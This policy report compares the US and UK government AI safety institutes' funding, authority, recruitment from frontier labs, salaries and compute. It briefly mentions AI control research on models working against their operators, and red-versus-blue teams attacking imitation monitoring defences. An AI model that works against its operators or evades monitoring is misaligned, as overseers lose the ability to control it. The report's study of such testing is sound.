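On paper, these budgets are not small compared with what the labs' evaluation teams cost. At $456,000 a person, a team of about 15, the size of Anthropic's red team in 2025, would cost around $7 million a year, which is less than the US institute already gets. But Anthropic pays its staff more than that estimate allows for, and the team can use the company's models, computers and other researchers without paying for them. A government institute has to buy or negotiate for most of those things, so it needs more money to do the same job.

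### Money without authority

Transformer argues that extra funding, even at British levels, might not give the US institute the authority to do its job. It cites the government's treatment of new models in 2026, when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The institute's staff appear to have tested an Anthropic model days before it went offline, but their results seem to have had little effect on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No lab or federal agency has a legal duty to listen to the institute, so even if a larger budget had paid for better tests, the people making the decision could still have ignored them.

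One option is to write the institute into law, as Obernolte's bill would. That would make it harder for a future administration to abolish, and the added stability might help with hiring. The law would mainly help the institute last, because it needn't require anyone to act on the institute's findings. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the bill the institute could do roughly what it does now, but slightly more of it and slightly better.

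Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, that would move the institute out of NIST, authorise $100 million for it and have it license independent auditors of AI models. Frontier labs would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Some lawmakers have considered moving the institute to the Department of Energy, War or State, since the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety testing. Obernolte's narrower bill would only order a study of moving the institute within Commerce.

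The FAS memo would instead make the institute's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The institute has since been given a loosely similar role, but without the legal standing. Two former officials told the Associated Press, for the ABC News story, that officials at the institute were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, so that the institute would have given up some independence to gain influence.

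The British case suggests that an institute can have influence without legal powers. The UK institute can't regulate anyone either, yet Transformer finds that it has more influence across its government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its larger budget probably helps, because other agencies have more reason to consult an institute that can answer their questions.

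The institute would also need money to use new powers. Obernolte argued for $100 million because the institute would have too many responsibilities for $20 million, even without the job of licensing auditors. At IFP's cost per head, the present appropriation pays for about 22 people to do all of this work.

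## Recruiting researchers from the labs

The UK institute grew from a single researcher in June 2023 to 100 or more technical staff, partly by hiring from the labs. The US institute has hired from the same small pool but has less than a third as many staff. Neither institute reports how many of its employees have worked at a frontier lab, which would be the most useful number for judging the gap.

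### What a headcount includes

Suppose an institute employs 180 people. Of these, 110 build and run tests, and 70 work on policy, operations and strategy. Twenty of the testers used to work at a frontier lab. The institute could truthfully give its size as 180 or 110, but only those 20 know firsthand how a lab works.

Even those 20 may have done different jobs. Jade Leung, one of the UK institute's best-known recruits, led OpenAI's work on the governance of AGI, which included regulation and safety protocols for future systems. That experience is useful to a government, but it isn't the same as knowing how to train a model or how to get its best performance in a test.

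Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the UK institute, tracked the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. When he arrived in June 2023, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience and had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the UK government put the team's total at over 50 years.

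| Date | Technical staff | Combined years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | Not given | Over 50 |
| October 2023 | Not given, but triple September's capacity | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not given |
| August 2025 | About 100 | Not given |
| November 2026 | Over 100 | Not given |

The total of 168 years doesn't show how much experience the team had inside frontier labs, because early recruits also came from the research groups Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Combined experience is also an odd measure, since one professor with 15 years counts for as much as five researchers with three years each, and a team of 23 gains 23 years every year without hiring anyone.

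The AI Security Institute's technical staff grew about threefold in the 15 months to August 2025. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at over 30 in May 2024, and a job advert from August 2025, *Research Director* (2025), mentioned a "100-person technical team". Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), had set a target of 50 to 60 technical staff by the end of 2024.

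Growth since then is harder to judge. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute still said it had "over 100 technical staff", which could mean 105 or 160, and that it was "scaling rapidly". Its *Current openings* listed eight jobs in October, at least four of which only invited people to express an interest. One listing can lead to several hires, but so few openings suggest that the institute wasn't about to double in size.

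### Who joined the UK institute

Leung joined in October 2023 and became chief technology officer the following May. The other prominent recruit, Geoffrey Irving, had co-led a team at Google Brain that used neural networks to prove theorems, then led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He is best known for "debate", a proposed way to supervise AI systems more capable than people, in which two systems argue against each other and a human judges. Hogarth recalled a potential recruit telling him in 2023 that the taskforce might get some good people, but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving".

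Irving accepted the job of research director in December 2023 and started in April 2024. He chose to take the months in between to travel with his family, walk around London and work on some mathematics. He later became chief scientist.

The institute also hired from universities. Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield came from Oxford as research directors, and Gal kept his post there. Summerfield, a neuroscientist, had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up, so a count of former lab employees would miss his knowledge of the lab. A more recent research director, Pawan Mudigonda, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms. *Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute advert that closed in September 2026, mentions unnamed former Anthropic staff.

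In an October 2023 UK government report, Hogarth described persuading leading researchers to join the government as the taskforce's hardest challenge. The obstacles included the labs' pay, their prestige and the chance to learn there. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people who lived near the labs.

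### How the British hiring exception works

British law normally requires departments to fill civil service jobs on merit, after a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, make exceptions if the needs of the service justify them. The Civil Service Commission (2024) counted 6,977 exceptions among 98,328 appointments in 2023/24, or about 7%.

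The institute approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024 about the speed of hiring. The people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The institute's parent department argued that the team had to be set up quickly and that it couldn't find the skills elsewhere in government.

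For senior jobs, a department usually has to ask the Commission to approve each exception. With the institute, the Commission piloted "class approvals" instead. The two sides first agree which kinds of role the exception covers and how the institute must assess candidates, including through technical and behavioural interviews. The institute can then hire anyone who meets these conditions without asking again. In return, the department regularly reports its appointments, and the Commission publishes the names of those at or above Pay Band 2, the second rung of the senior civil service. The pilot was limited to a small number of people at first. The Commission raised the limit as it gained confidence in the institute's reporting, and later extended the method to other organisations.

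The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people the institute appointed under the exception, with notification dates from April to October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, a chief information security officer, and several research and software engineers. The engineers are presumably listed because of their pay, since the threshold can refer to salary as well as grade. All 15 have temporary 24-month appointments.

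Departments can also appoint less senior staff by exception, usually for up to two years, and can approve these appointments themselves. In July and August 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made 16 appointments by exception, nearly all below the senior civil service. In its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, the department said that many of its recent appointments by exception were technical staff for the institute.

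The exception removes the open competition but leaves quite a lot of process. The red team advert lists up to six stages:

1. An initial assessment of the application
2. A screening call
3. A research interview
4. A technical assessment
5. A behavioural interview
6. A final interview with senior leaders

All of that would be hard to fit into a week, and the Commission gives no figure for how long the institute now takes.

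Recruits also need a criminal record check and basic security clearance before they can start. The institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a further counter-terrorist check, for which British departments usually expect about three years' residence in the country. Higher clearance typically requires five or ten years. The institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, so a researcher who has just moved from California could probably get a job there but might have to wait years to see secret material. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that long and restrictive clearance procedures can keep experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. This is a serious problem for the institute because its case rests partly on access to classified knowledge.

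Wallich also thought that name-blind recruitment and standardised interview panels, both meant to make hiring fairer, can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. A panel that can't see a candidate's name can't look up their papers or code, which may be the best evidence of ability in this field. Wallich said the class approvals sped up hiring while keeping interviews and oversight.

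Another route is secondment, in which someone works at the institute for a time and then returns to their employer. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang joined the taskforce this way in 2023 from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit they had co-founded. The 2025 research director post was also open to secondees, with a minimum commitment of 12 months. Britain's agreement with the US institute in April 2024 provided for transfers of experts between the two institutes, and a partnership with Canada followed in May.

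### A British unit that hired slowly

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for civil servants, is a useful comparison because the government set it up in November 2023, the same month as the institute, and it belonged to the same department. In the financial year to March 2025 it spent £5 million of its £12 million budget, according to Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), which relayed a Financial Times report. The department attributed the shortfall mainly to "delays in recruitment". By June 2025 the Incubator had 46 employees, though ministers had promised 70 in February 2024.

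The unit's recent job adverts had drawn nearly 250 applications, according to a person familiar with the matter, so a lack of interest probably wasn't the main problem. The department disputed that it had trouble hiring and said finding the best people takes time.

The institute roughly tripled its technical staff over much the same period. The class approvals may explain part of the difference, but the institute could also offer safety researchers unreleased models to work on, freedom to publish and, for senior staff, higher salaries. The comparison shows that a British unit with money and applicants can still fail to fill its jobs, so the institute's growth was not guaranteed.

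### The US institute's staff

The US institute's best-known recruit from a lab is Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. He once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, then co-founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations arm later became METR. In 2023 he joined the British taskforce's advisory board.

The institute also tried to hire a leader from Anthropic, Collin Burns, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that the institute is small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

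The US institute publishes no headcount, but Transformer puts the UK institute's staff at more than three times the American number. If that comparison covers only technical staff and the UK institute has 100 of them, the US institute has at most 33, the same number its fiscal 2026 funding could support at IFP's rates. But Transformer doesn't specify technical staff, and 100 is only the minimum for the UK. If the UK institute has 180 people in all, the American total could be nearly 60.

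In the United States, an agency facing a severe shortage of candidates can use direct-hire authority to skip the usual ranking of applicants. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 also lets agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. The act doesn't cover companies, so the institute could borrow a professor, but a researcher at OpenAI would have to resign before joining. The institute doesn't publish how many people it has recruited by each route.

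### The argument for hiring from the labs

It seems natural to think that a government can close the gap by hiring the people who have the expertise. The argument depends on five premises:

1. The expertise that governments lack is mostly in the heads of people at the labs.
2. A government can persuade enough of those people to join.
3. Their knowledge stays useful after they leave.
4. They will test a former employer's model as hard as any other.
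5. The institute keeps enough of the knowledge when a recruit moves on.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving said that people often asked him about the move because they were considering something similar. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the safety research he would have wanted to do fitted better inside a lab, which had more resources and closer access to the newest models. In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote in 2026 as he prepared to leave the institute, he called that "a bad take". Some work does go most smoothly inside a company, such as experiments that need the largest training runs or a full view of a frontier model's internals. But he had come to think that this was only a small part of the useful work, and that the labs' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of "groupthink".

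Irving isn't neutral, since the same essay encourages readers to apply to the institute and announces his plan to start a nonprofit. But he knows both sides well, and he was admitting to a mistake. His point is stronger for research in general than for testing a particular model, so the first premise is only partly true. Someone inventing a better way to monitor AI systems can do much of the work on an older model, but judging next month's release requires the inside access that recruits lose when they leave a lab.

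Governments seem able to attract good people, since Irving and Christiano were both senior researchers with plenty of other options. Without a count of former lab staff, it is less clear whether governments can attract enough such people. Wallich told GovInsider that public institutions' spending and headcount on AI safety don't grow as fast as private research and development. An institute could therefore hire steadily and still fall further behind the labs.

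#### Knowledge that goes out of date

Irving's essay also shows how quickly inside knowledge can go out of date. The institute researches AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is working against its operators. When the programme began, no developer had such protections, so the researchers split into teams that built imitation defences and teams that attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since installed real monitoring systems for this purpose. A recruit who left either company before then would have no inside knowledge of how those systems work. Leung left OpenAI in 2023, and Christiano left earlier.

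One reply is that researchers' skills stay useful longer than the facts they learned at a lab. A researcher who has run hundreds of experiments on language models can often tell when a low score comes from a badly written prompt or a broken tool, and that ability should carry over to the next model. The institutes also keep learning from the labs after hiring someone. The red team at the UK's AI Security Institute works with Anthropic and OpenAI on safeguards, and the institute says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches.

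New recruits also help, which is one advantage of the two-year appointments. If an institute hired people straight from the labs at a steady rate and each stayed two years, its former lab staff would have left their labs one year earlier on average. If each stayed six years, the average would be three years. In a field that moves this fast, some turnover is useful, as long as the institute can keep finding replacements.

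#### Ties to a former employer

The case for outside testers rests partly on their independence from the companies, and an institute full of former lab employees is less obviously independent. A tester may have friends at the company, still own its shares, or hope to return. These ties could affect an evaluation without making its results false. For example, a tester might accept the lab's explanation for a strange finding too quickly, or let the lab decide which risks deserve attention.

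The taskforce's recruits had to follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy and, on leaving, the standard business appointment rules, which can delay or restrict the jobs former officials take. These rules deal reasonably well with shares and job offers, but they can't do much about friendships or the habit of seeing a problem the way one's old colleagues do. Judging by Irving's remark about groupthink, the habit may be the larger problem, because an honest recruit can still bring a lab's assumptions along. Hiring from universities and the security services as well partly addresses this.

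Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board shows how close the ties can become. His supporters could say that the board gains a member who takes the risks seriously and understands the tests. But if he kept any part in the institute's work on OpenAI, he would be helping to test models from a company he also helps oversee. Even if he stepped back from that work entirely, his colleagues would be testing the models of a company with a board member they know well.

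Some evidence suggests that recruits don't go easy on the labs. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, so former lab staff are evidently not stopping the institute from embarrassing the labs. This evidence is only moderate, because the labs write those documents and outsiders can't count the problems that testers missed or didn't pursue.

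An institute that refused to hire anyone who had worked at a frontier lab would avoid most of these conflicts of interest, but it would lose many of the people best able to notice when a lab's test is weak. A more practical rule would bar recruits from working on their former employer's models for a year or two. The UK institute, with more than 100 technical staff, could probably manage that. It would be harder for the US institute, where the only person who understands a particular test might have to step aside.

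#### Dependence on a few people

Hogarth wrote in 2024 that "talent density is key". A small group of exceptional people can set up good tests quickly, but an institute that relies on them is vulnerable when they leave. According to the August 2025 advert, new research directors would shape the institute's strategy with Irving and Leung. Within little more than a year, Irving had announced that he was leaving for family reasons, and Leung had given up her full-time roles. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributed Leung's change of role to personal circumstances.

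Neither left completely, as Leung became vice-chair and Irving planned to stay on as an adviser. Irving also said the institute had "a deep bench", which is plausible given its many technical staff and separate team leaders. Inspect, the evaluation software the institute released in 2024, also helps when staff leave, because a new employee can rerun an old test without asking the person who wrote it. Judgement about which test to build next is harder to write down, and in October 2026 the institute was still inviting expressions of interest in a research director role.

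The two-year terms make this problem worse, though they also keep the staff's knowledge current. If the 15 appointments on the Commission's list began around when the department reported them, they will all end between April and October 2027. The institute would then have to extend the appointments, find the same people permanent jobs, or replace its heads of testing and alignment within a few months of each other.

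## Pay: what governments offer and what labs offer

When those two-year appointments end in 2027, the UK institute will have to compete with the labs for replacements. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a London job advert from mid-2026, offers £260,000 to £370,000 a year, which is 1.8 to 2.6 times the institute's usual top salary. Anthropic also gives its staff shares. This gap explains less about who works for governments than people tend to assume.

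### What counts as pay

A base salary is the fixed amount an employee earns each year. The UK institute's testers also get a cash allowance and an employer's pension contribution that they can't spend until they retire. Lab staff may also get a bonus and equity, which is shares in the company that usually become theirs in instalments over several years.

Pay comparisons often set one side's total against the other's base salary. For example, Anthropic's top London salary of £370,000 is 4.8 times the institute's top base salary of £76,475, but the institute also pays an allowance that nearly doubles that base. With the allowance included, the ratio of cash pay is 2.6.

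*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, compares the 2025 ceiling on most federal salaries, $195,200, with a median of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. The second figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website that normally counts shares and bonuses as pay, so here too some of the difference comes from comparing a salary with a whole pay package.

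### British pay

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a November 2026 advert for its cyber team, lists five pay levels. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000.

| Level | Base salary | Technical talent allowance | Total cash pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £40,850 | £24,150 to £34,150 | £65,000 to £75,000 |
| 4 | £48,540 | £36,460 to £46,460 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| 5 | £63,165 | £41,835 to £51,835 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
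| 6 | £76,475 | £48,525 to £58,525 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
| 7 | £76,475 | £68,525 | £145,000 |

Civil service base salaries depend on grade. The allowance lets the institute pay a specialist much more than a policy official of the same grade. Without it, the institute could pay a researcher £145,000 only by grading them as a far more senior official. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the allowance accounts for the whole difference in pay between them.

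The institute puts these jobs outside the government's standard pay framework for digital, data and technology staff because, it says, they require deep technical expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures.

The pension adds less than its headline rate suggests. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security researcher*, an older advert, lists top-level pay of £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. By August 2026 the institute was offering an employer's pension contribution of 28.97% of the base only. At that rate the contribution is £19,923, which brings the package to about £165,000. The same rate on the full £145,000 would give £42,007, so excluding the allowance costs a top-level recruit about £22,000 a year in pension contributions.

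The AI Security Institute has since raised the top base salary twice, first to £74,605 and then to £76,475, but it cut the allowance by the same amount each time, so total cash pay at the top stayed at £145,000. Only the pension grew, and at the same 28.97% rate the package would now be about £167,000. The institute already paid senior technical staff up to £145,000 in August 2025, so inflation has reduced the real value of that salary. It said then that it would consider paying research directors more.

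### American pay

Most US federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades with ten steps each. The law caps the scale at a rate set for senior officials. In Washington, this cap limited pay in the top grade, GS-15, to $195,200 in 2025. The cap is $197,200 in the 2026 pay table from OPM, the government's personnel agency. A GS-15 employee in Washington starts at $169,279 and reaches the cap at the sixth step, so the last four steps bring no raise.

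The US institute's parent agency, NIST, uses its own pay-for-performance system with a few broad bands instead of 15 grades, but its adverts for the institute have the same pay ceiling. In December, NIST (2025) offered an AI research scientist $120,579 to $195,200 in either Washington or San Francisco. Two months later, NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200.

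Mahmood writes that agencies can add yearly bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, within a firm limit on total pay that was $250,600 in 2025. On a salary of $195,200, a 25% bonus would bring the total to $244,000. A 50% bonus would bring it to $292,800, so the employee could receive only $250,600 that year.

OPM could allow salaries above even that limit for certain AI jobs through "critical position pay". For senior researchers and team leads, IFP points to NIST's authority for senior scientific posts and to "excepted service" appointments, which fall outside the usual hiring rules. NIST can also hire a limited number of "critical technical experts". A 2026 Senate bill would extend that authority through 2035, according to a summary on congress.wiki.

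Britain's usual top salary of £145,000 is $194,300 at October's exchange rate of $1.34 to the pound, about 1.5% below the usual American ceiling. The British institute is much richer than the American one, but it doesn't normally pay its best testers more.

### What the labs advertise

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has advertised the widest pay range. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* offered $320,000 to $850,000 in early 2026 and was open to both ordinary researchers and senior people who would set the team's research strategy. *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* had the same range. A later listing for the cyber job lowered the maximum to $485,000, so $850,000 is a poor guide to typical tester pay.

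Anthropic's safeguards team also hires testers. *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) offers $320,000 to $405,000 for attacking the company's products to find weaknesses before criminals do. In London, *Software Engineer, Safeguards Infrastructure* (2026) offers £255,000 to £325,000 for building systems that detect unwanted behaviour by models.

OpenAI's pay for this kind of work appears to have risen during 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* described a Preparedness job on self-improving AI at $295,000 to $445,000, and OpenAI later advertised what seems to be the same job at $380,000 to $500,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* lists that higher range too. Preparedness has also advertised for a threat modeler at $325,000 and a data scientist at $347,000 to $400,000. Shibu's *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay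 Someone $555,000* (2025) gives a base salary of $555,000 for the head of the team. All these jobs come with shares.

Google DeepMind's salaries are much lower. Its *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026) asks for five years' experience with deep learning or large models and offers $174,000 to $253,000 in the United States, plus a target bonus of 15% and shares. The job is also open in London, but Google gives no British salary.

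| Employer | Job | City | Salary, without bonus or shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Technical staff, all levels | London | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher | London | £260,000 to £370,000 |
| Anthropic | Safeguards engineer | London | £255,000 to £325,000 |
| US institute | AI security researcher | Not given | $121,785 to $197,200 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team, cyber | San Francisco | $320,000 to $485,000 |
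| OpenAI | Preparedness, cyber | San Francisco | $380,000 to $500,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier risk assessment | San Francisco | $174,000 to $253,000 |

### The same work in the same city

Anthropic's alignment job is the best match in London, because one of its two subjects is AI control, which the UK institute also researches. Anthropic's salary range for the job runs from 1.8 to 2.6 times the institute's usual maximum. The midpoint of Anthropic's range, £315,000, is about 2.5 times the midpoint for the institute's senior staff, who earn £105,000 to £145,000. It is three times the midpoint of the institute's full range, but that overstates the gap because the full range includes beginners.

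The gap seems to have widened in 2026. Around the start of the year, Anthropic advertised the same London job at £250,000 to £270,000, so its top salary was then 1.9 times the institute's. The later range may cover more senior people, but its lower end rose too.

OpenAI's pay is harder to compare. Its *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* role covers both San Francisco and London at $380,000 to $500,000, but OpenAI notes that pay can vary with location. It also lists a London job in model training at £170,000 to £445,000. That job isn't evaluation work, although a good evaluator might well be qualified for it.

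In San Francisco, where the US institute also has an office, the top salaries for the Anthropic and OpenAI cyber jobs are both about 2.5 times the federal ceiling of $197,200. Google DeepMind's top salary is 1.3 times the ceiling, or 1.5 times with the target bonus. The bottom of DeepMind's range is below the federal ceiling, at least before bonus and shares.

### Shares

None of these adverts gives the value of the shares, which could change the ratios considerably. A hypothetical London researcher might have a salary of £300,000 and a grant of shares worth £400,000, a quarter of which she receives each year. At the original share price, she would make £400,000 a year, or 2.8 times the institute's maximum. If the price doubled before the first instalment, she would make £500,000 that year, or 3.4 times the maximum, and if it halved, she would make £350,000, or 2.4 times the maximum.

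Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 gave its shares a public price and should, in time, make them easier to sell. Employees who already own a lot of shares may no longer need a high salary, and some might accept £145,000 for government work they think is important. But employees who resign normally lose any shares they have not yet received, so a rising share price makes it more expensive to leave.

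Mahmood writes that AI experts are often reluctant to join the US government because they would have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies. NIST requires the US institute's security researchers to file a financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after. Recruits who sell their shares at a fair price keep the money but give up any later gains. For someone who expects their lab to keep growing quickly, those gains could matter more than the salary.

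### Whether the gap keeps experts out

Good evaluators can earn two or three times as much at a lab, so many people conclude that governments can't hire them. They reason that most evaluators with that choice will take the higher pay, and that a government institute, which needs the same people as full-time staff, will have to hire those the labs didn't want.

The claim about earnings is broadly true, although Google DeepMind's salaries show that the gap varies. Mahmood also cites reports of a pay package of up to $1.5 billion at Meta. Packages like that go to a handful of people hired to build models, so they are a poor guide to what it costs to hire a tester.

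Most people may not choose the job that pays more. Mahmood thinks federal pay is uncompetitive, but he writes that many top AI researchers choose an employer for its mission. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns accepted government jobs when they could have worked at a lab.

These cases show that some excellent people will accept lower pay, but not how many. People who turn down a government offer rarely announce it, and neither institute publishes what share of its offers candidates refuse. A large number of applications is also only weak evidence of how many would accept. The US Tech Force, a federal programme for technical staff, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for about 1,000 places, but registering interest takes little effort, and most of those people have probably never had an offer from a frontier lab.

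An institute may be able to fill its posts even if most qualified people would refuse its pay. Suppose 1,000 people could do a senior evaluator's job well, and one in 20 would do it for half the pay. That leaves 50 candidates, which might be enough for an institute of modest size. But if the institute needs a specialist in one kind of biology test, and only 20 such people exist, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95^20, or about 36%, assuming the same odds and independent decisions. Low pay is therefore likely to do more harm in narrow specialisms than across the whole staff.

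#### Mission and access

The UK institute offers candidates direct influence on how governments deal with AI, freedom from product pressure, and access to several companies' models before release. A lab can't easily match that access, because its testers mainly work on its own models. A researcher who wants to know whether all the leading models share a weakness has a good reason to prefer the institute.

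Mission gives governments less of an advantage, because labs can appeal to it too. Anthropic tells applicants to its red team that the team aims to make "the entire world safer", and the team's results can change how the company releases a model. A candidate who believes that can have both the mission and higher pay at the lab. Government work should appeal most to people who doubt that a company can police itself.

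Governments have traditionally made up for lower pay with job security, but these jobs offer little of it. The British appointments made without open competition end after 24 months. NIST's security researchers may have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose their jobs unless someone certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest".

#### Hiring people earlier

An institute could partly avoid competing with the labs on pay by hiring people before the labs make them offers. The UK institute's lowest advertised level pays £65,000 to £75,000, which is more than British universities usually pay researchers who have just finished a doctorate. The institute can then train these recruits by having them work with unreleased models.

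The labs also recruit at this stage. The Anthropic Fellows programme, which offers temporary, mentored research posts, pays £2,310 a week in London, or about £120,000 over a full year. That is at least 60% more than the pay at the institute's lowest level. The American stipend is $3,850 a week, which would come to $200,200 a year, slightly above the normal federal ceiling for the most experienced staff. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing. A fellow who doesn't get a permanent job at a lab afterwards might be a very good recruit for an institute.

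Hiring people early in their careers can't fill every gap. A new graduate can learn to run tests fairly quickly, but is much less likely to know when a lab's explanation of a strange result is wrong. Pay also becomes a problem again once recruits have two or three years' experience and labs start trying to hire them.

#### Borrowing people

Governments can borrow experts or employ them part-time. During a secondment, an expert's usual employer can keep paying some or all of their salary, so they needn't take a pay cut. American agencies can share the cost of people they borrow from universities and nonprofits. They can also appoint "special government employees", who work up to 130 days a year, about half the working days, and keep their private jobs. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invites guest researchers.

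Borrowing staff who stay on their employer's payroll works well for a professor of virology who spends two months designing a test, but badly for lab employees. They have the most useful inside knowledge, but they would be checking the industry's claims while a lab paid their salaries.

#### What matching the labs would cost

The UK institute could afford to pay much more. If its 100 technical staff earn £105,000 on average, the middle of its range, raising that average to £260,000, the bottom of Anthropic's London range, would cost £15.5 million a year before payroll taxes. That is about a quarter of the £60 million budget planned for 2026/27. Raising only the 20 hardest posts from £145,000 to £260,000 each would cost £2.3 million.

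The harder problem is political, because ministers would have to defend paying dozens of civil servants well above the prime minister's salary, and other departments would ask for the same treatment. Even with higher pay, the institute could not offer shares, and the labs could raise salaries again.

Until the US institute has vacancies, higher pay won't bring in new testers, though it might help keep the ones it has. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, none of which was hiring. The institute also requires US citizenship and in-person work, which rule out many candidates at any salary.

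## Compute: what the institutes can use and what they need

The median researcher at OpenAI uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, about three times the US institute's usual top salary. A tester who chooses a government job over a lab therefore probably gives up a lot of computing power as well as pay. How much this matters depends on the work, since some tests need almost no compute of the institute's own, while some research needs a large part of a supercomputer.

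### What testers use compute for

Testers usually send text to a closed model through the lab's interface, and the model runs on the lab's expensive chips. The institute needs only ordinary servers for its tools and simulated networks. The lab can charge by the amount of text or waive the bill. It can also prepare a special version of the model, as it did for the test in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), where both models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. However, testers can do only what the interface allows, and the lab may be able to see their questions.

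To run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, an institute has to find its own chips, with at least enough memory to hold the model. If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least 13 chips. In practice the testers would probably use 16, which is two standard servers, to leave room for the model's working memory. An institute could own that many chips or rent them from a cloud company. When it runs the model this way, nobody outside sees its questions, and its staff can look inside the model as it runs.

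Training takes the most compute, but the amount varies enormously. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Suppose researchers retrain a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens to test how easily a thief could remove its safeguards. That takes 6 × 70 billion × 100 million, or 4.2 × 10^19 operations. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, the retraining takes about 29 chip-hours, or 29 hours on one chip. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, it costs about $73.

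Training a large model from scratch takes far more compute. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take roughly 25 million chip-hours by the same rule. FAS notes that Meta used a cluster of 16,000 H100s. No institute needs to train a large model to test one, but a few research questions, such as how a dangerous ability first appears during training, are hard to study any other way.

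Some experiments on closed models require a full copy of the weights. The lab can run them for the testers, or it can give the institute a copy, which the institute must then protect from theft. The FAS memo cites an estimate that a cluster for verifying and evaluating frontier models would need only 128 to 512 of the best chips. Security would be harder to provide than the chips. The memo recommends a facility with no connection to outside networks, built to the highest security level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. It cites the consulting firm Gladstone AI's view that neither existing data centres nor the labs are that secure.

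### Britain's public supercomputers

The AI Security Institute advertises "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of compute in the AI Research Resource (AIRR) and the exascale supercomputing programme. AIRR is a group of publicly funded supercomputers for AI research. The £1.5 billion is the value of machines that many people share, so the institute can't spend it. "Priority" presumably means its jobs run before other users' jobs.

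| Machine | Place | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | Cambridge | 1,024 from Intel | Running since 2023 |
| Isambard-AI, first stage | Bristol | 168 from Nvidia | Opened in 2024 |
| Isambard-AI, complete | Bristol | 5,448 from Nvidia | Opened in 2025 |
| Zenith | Cambridge | Not given | Listed in 2026 |
| National supercomputer | Edinburgh | Not yet chosen | Service expected in early 2028 |

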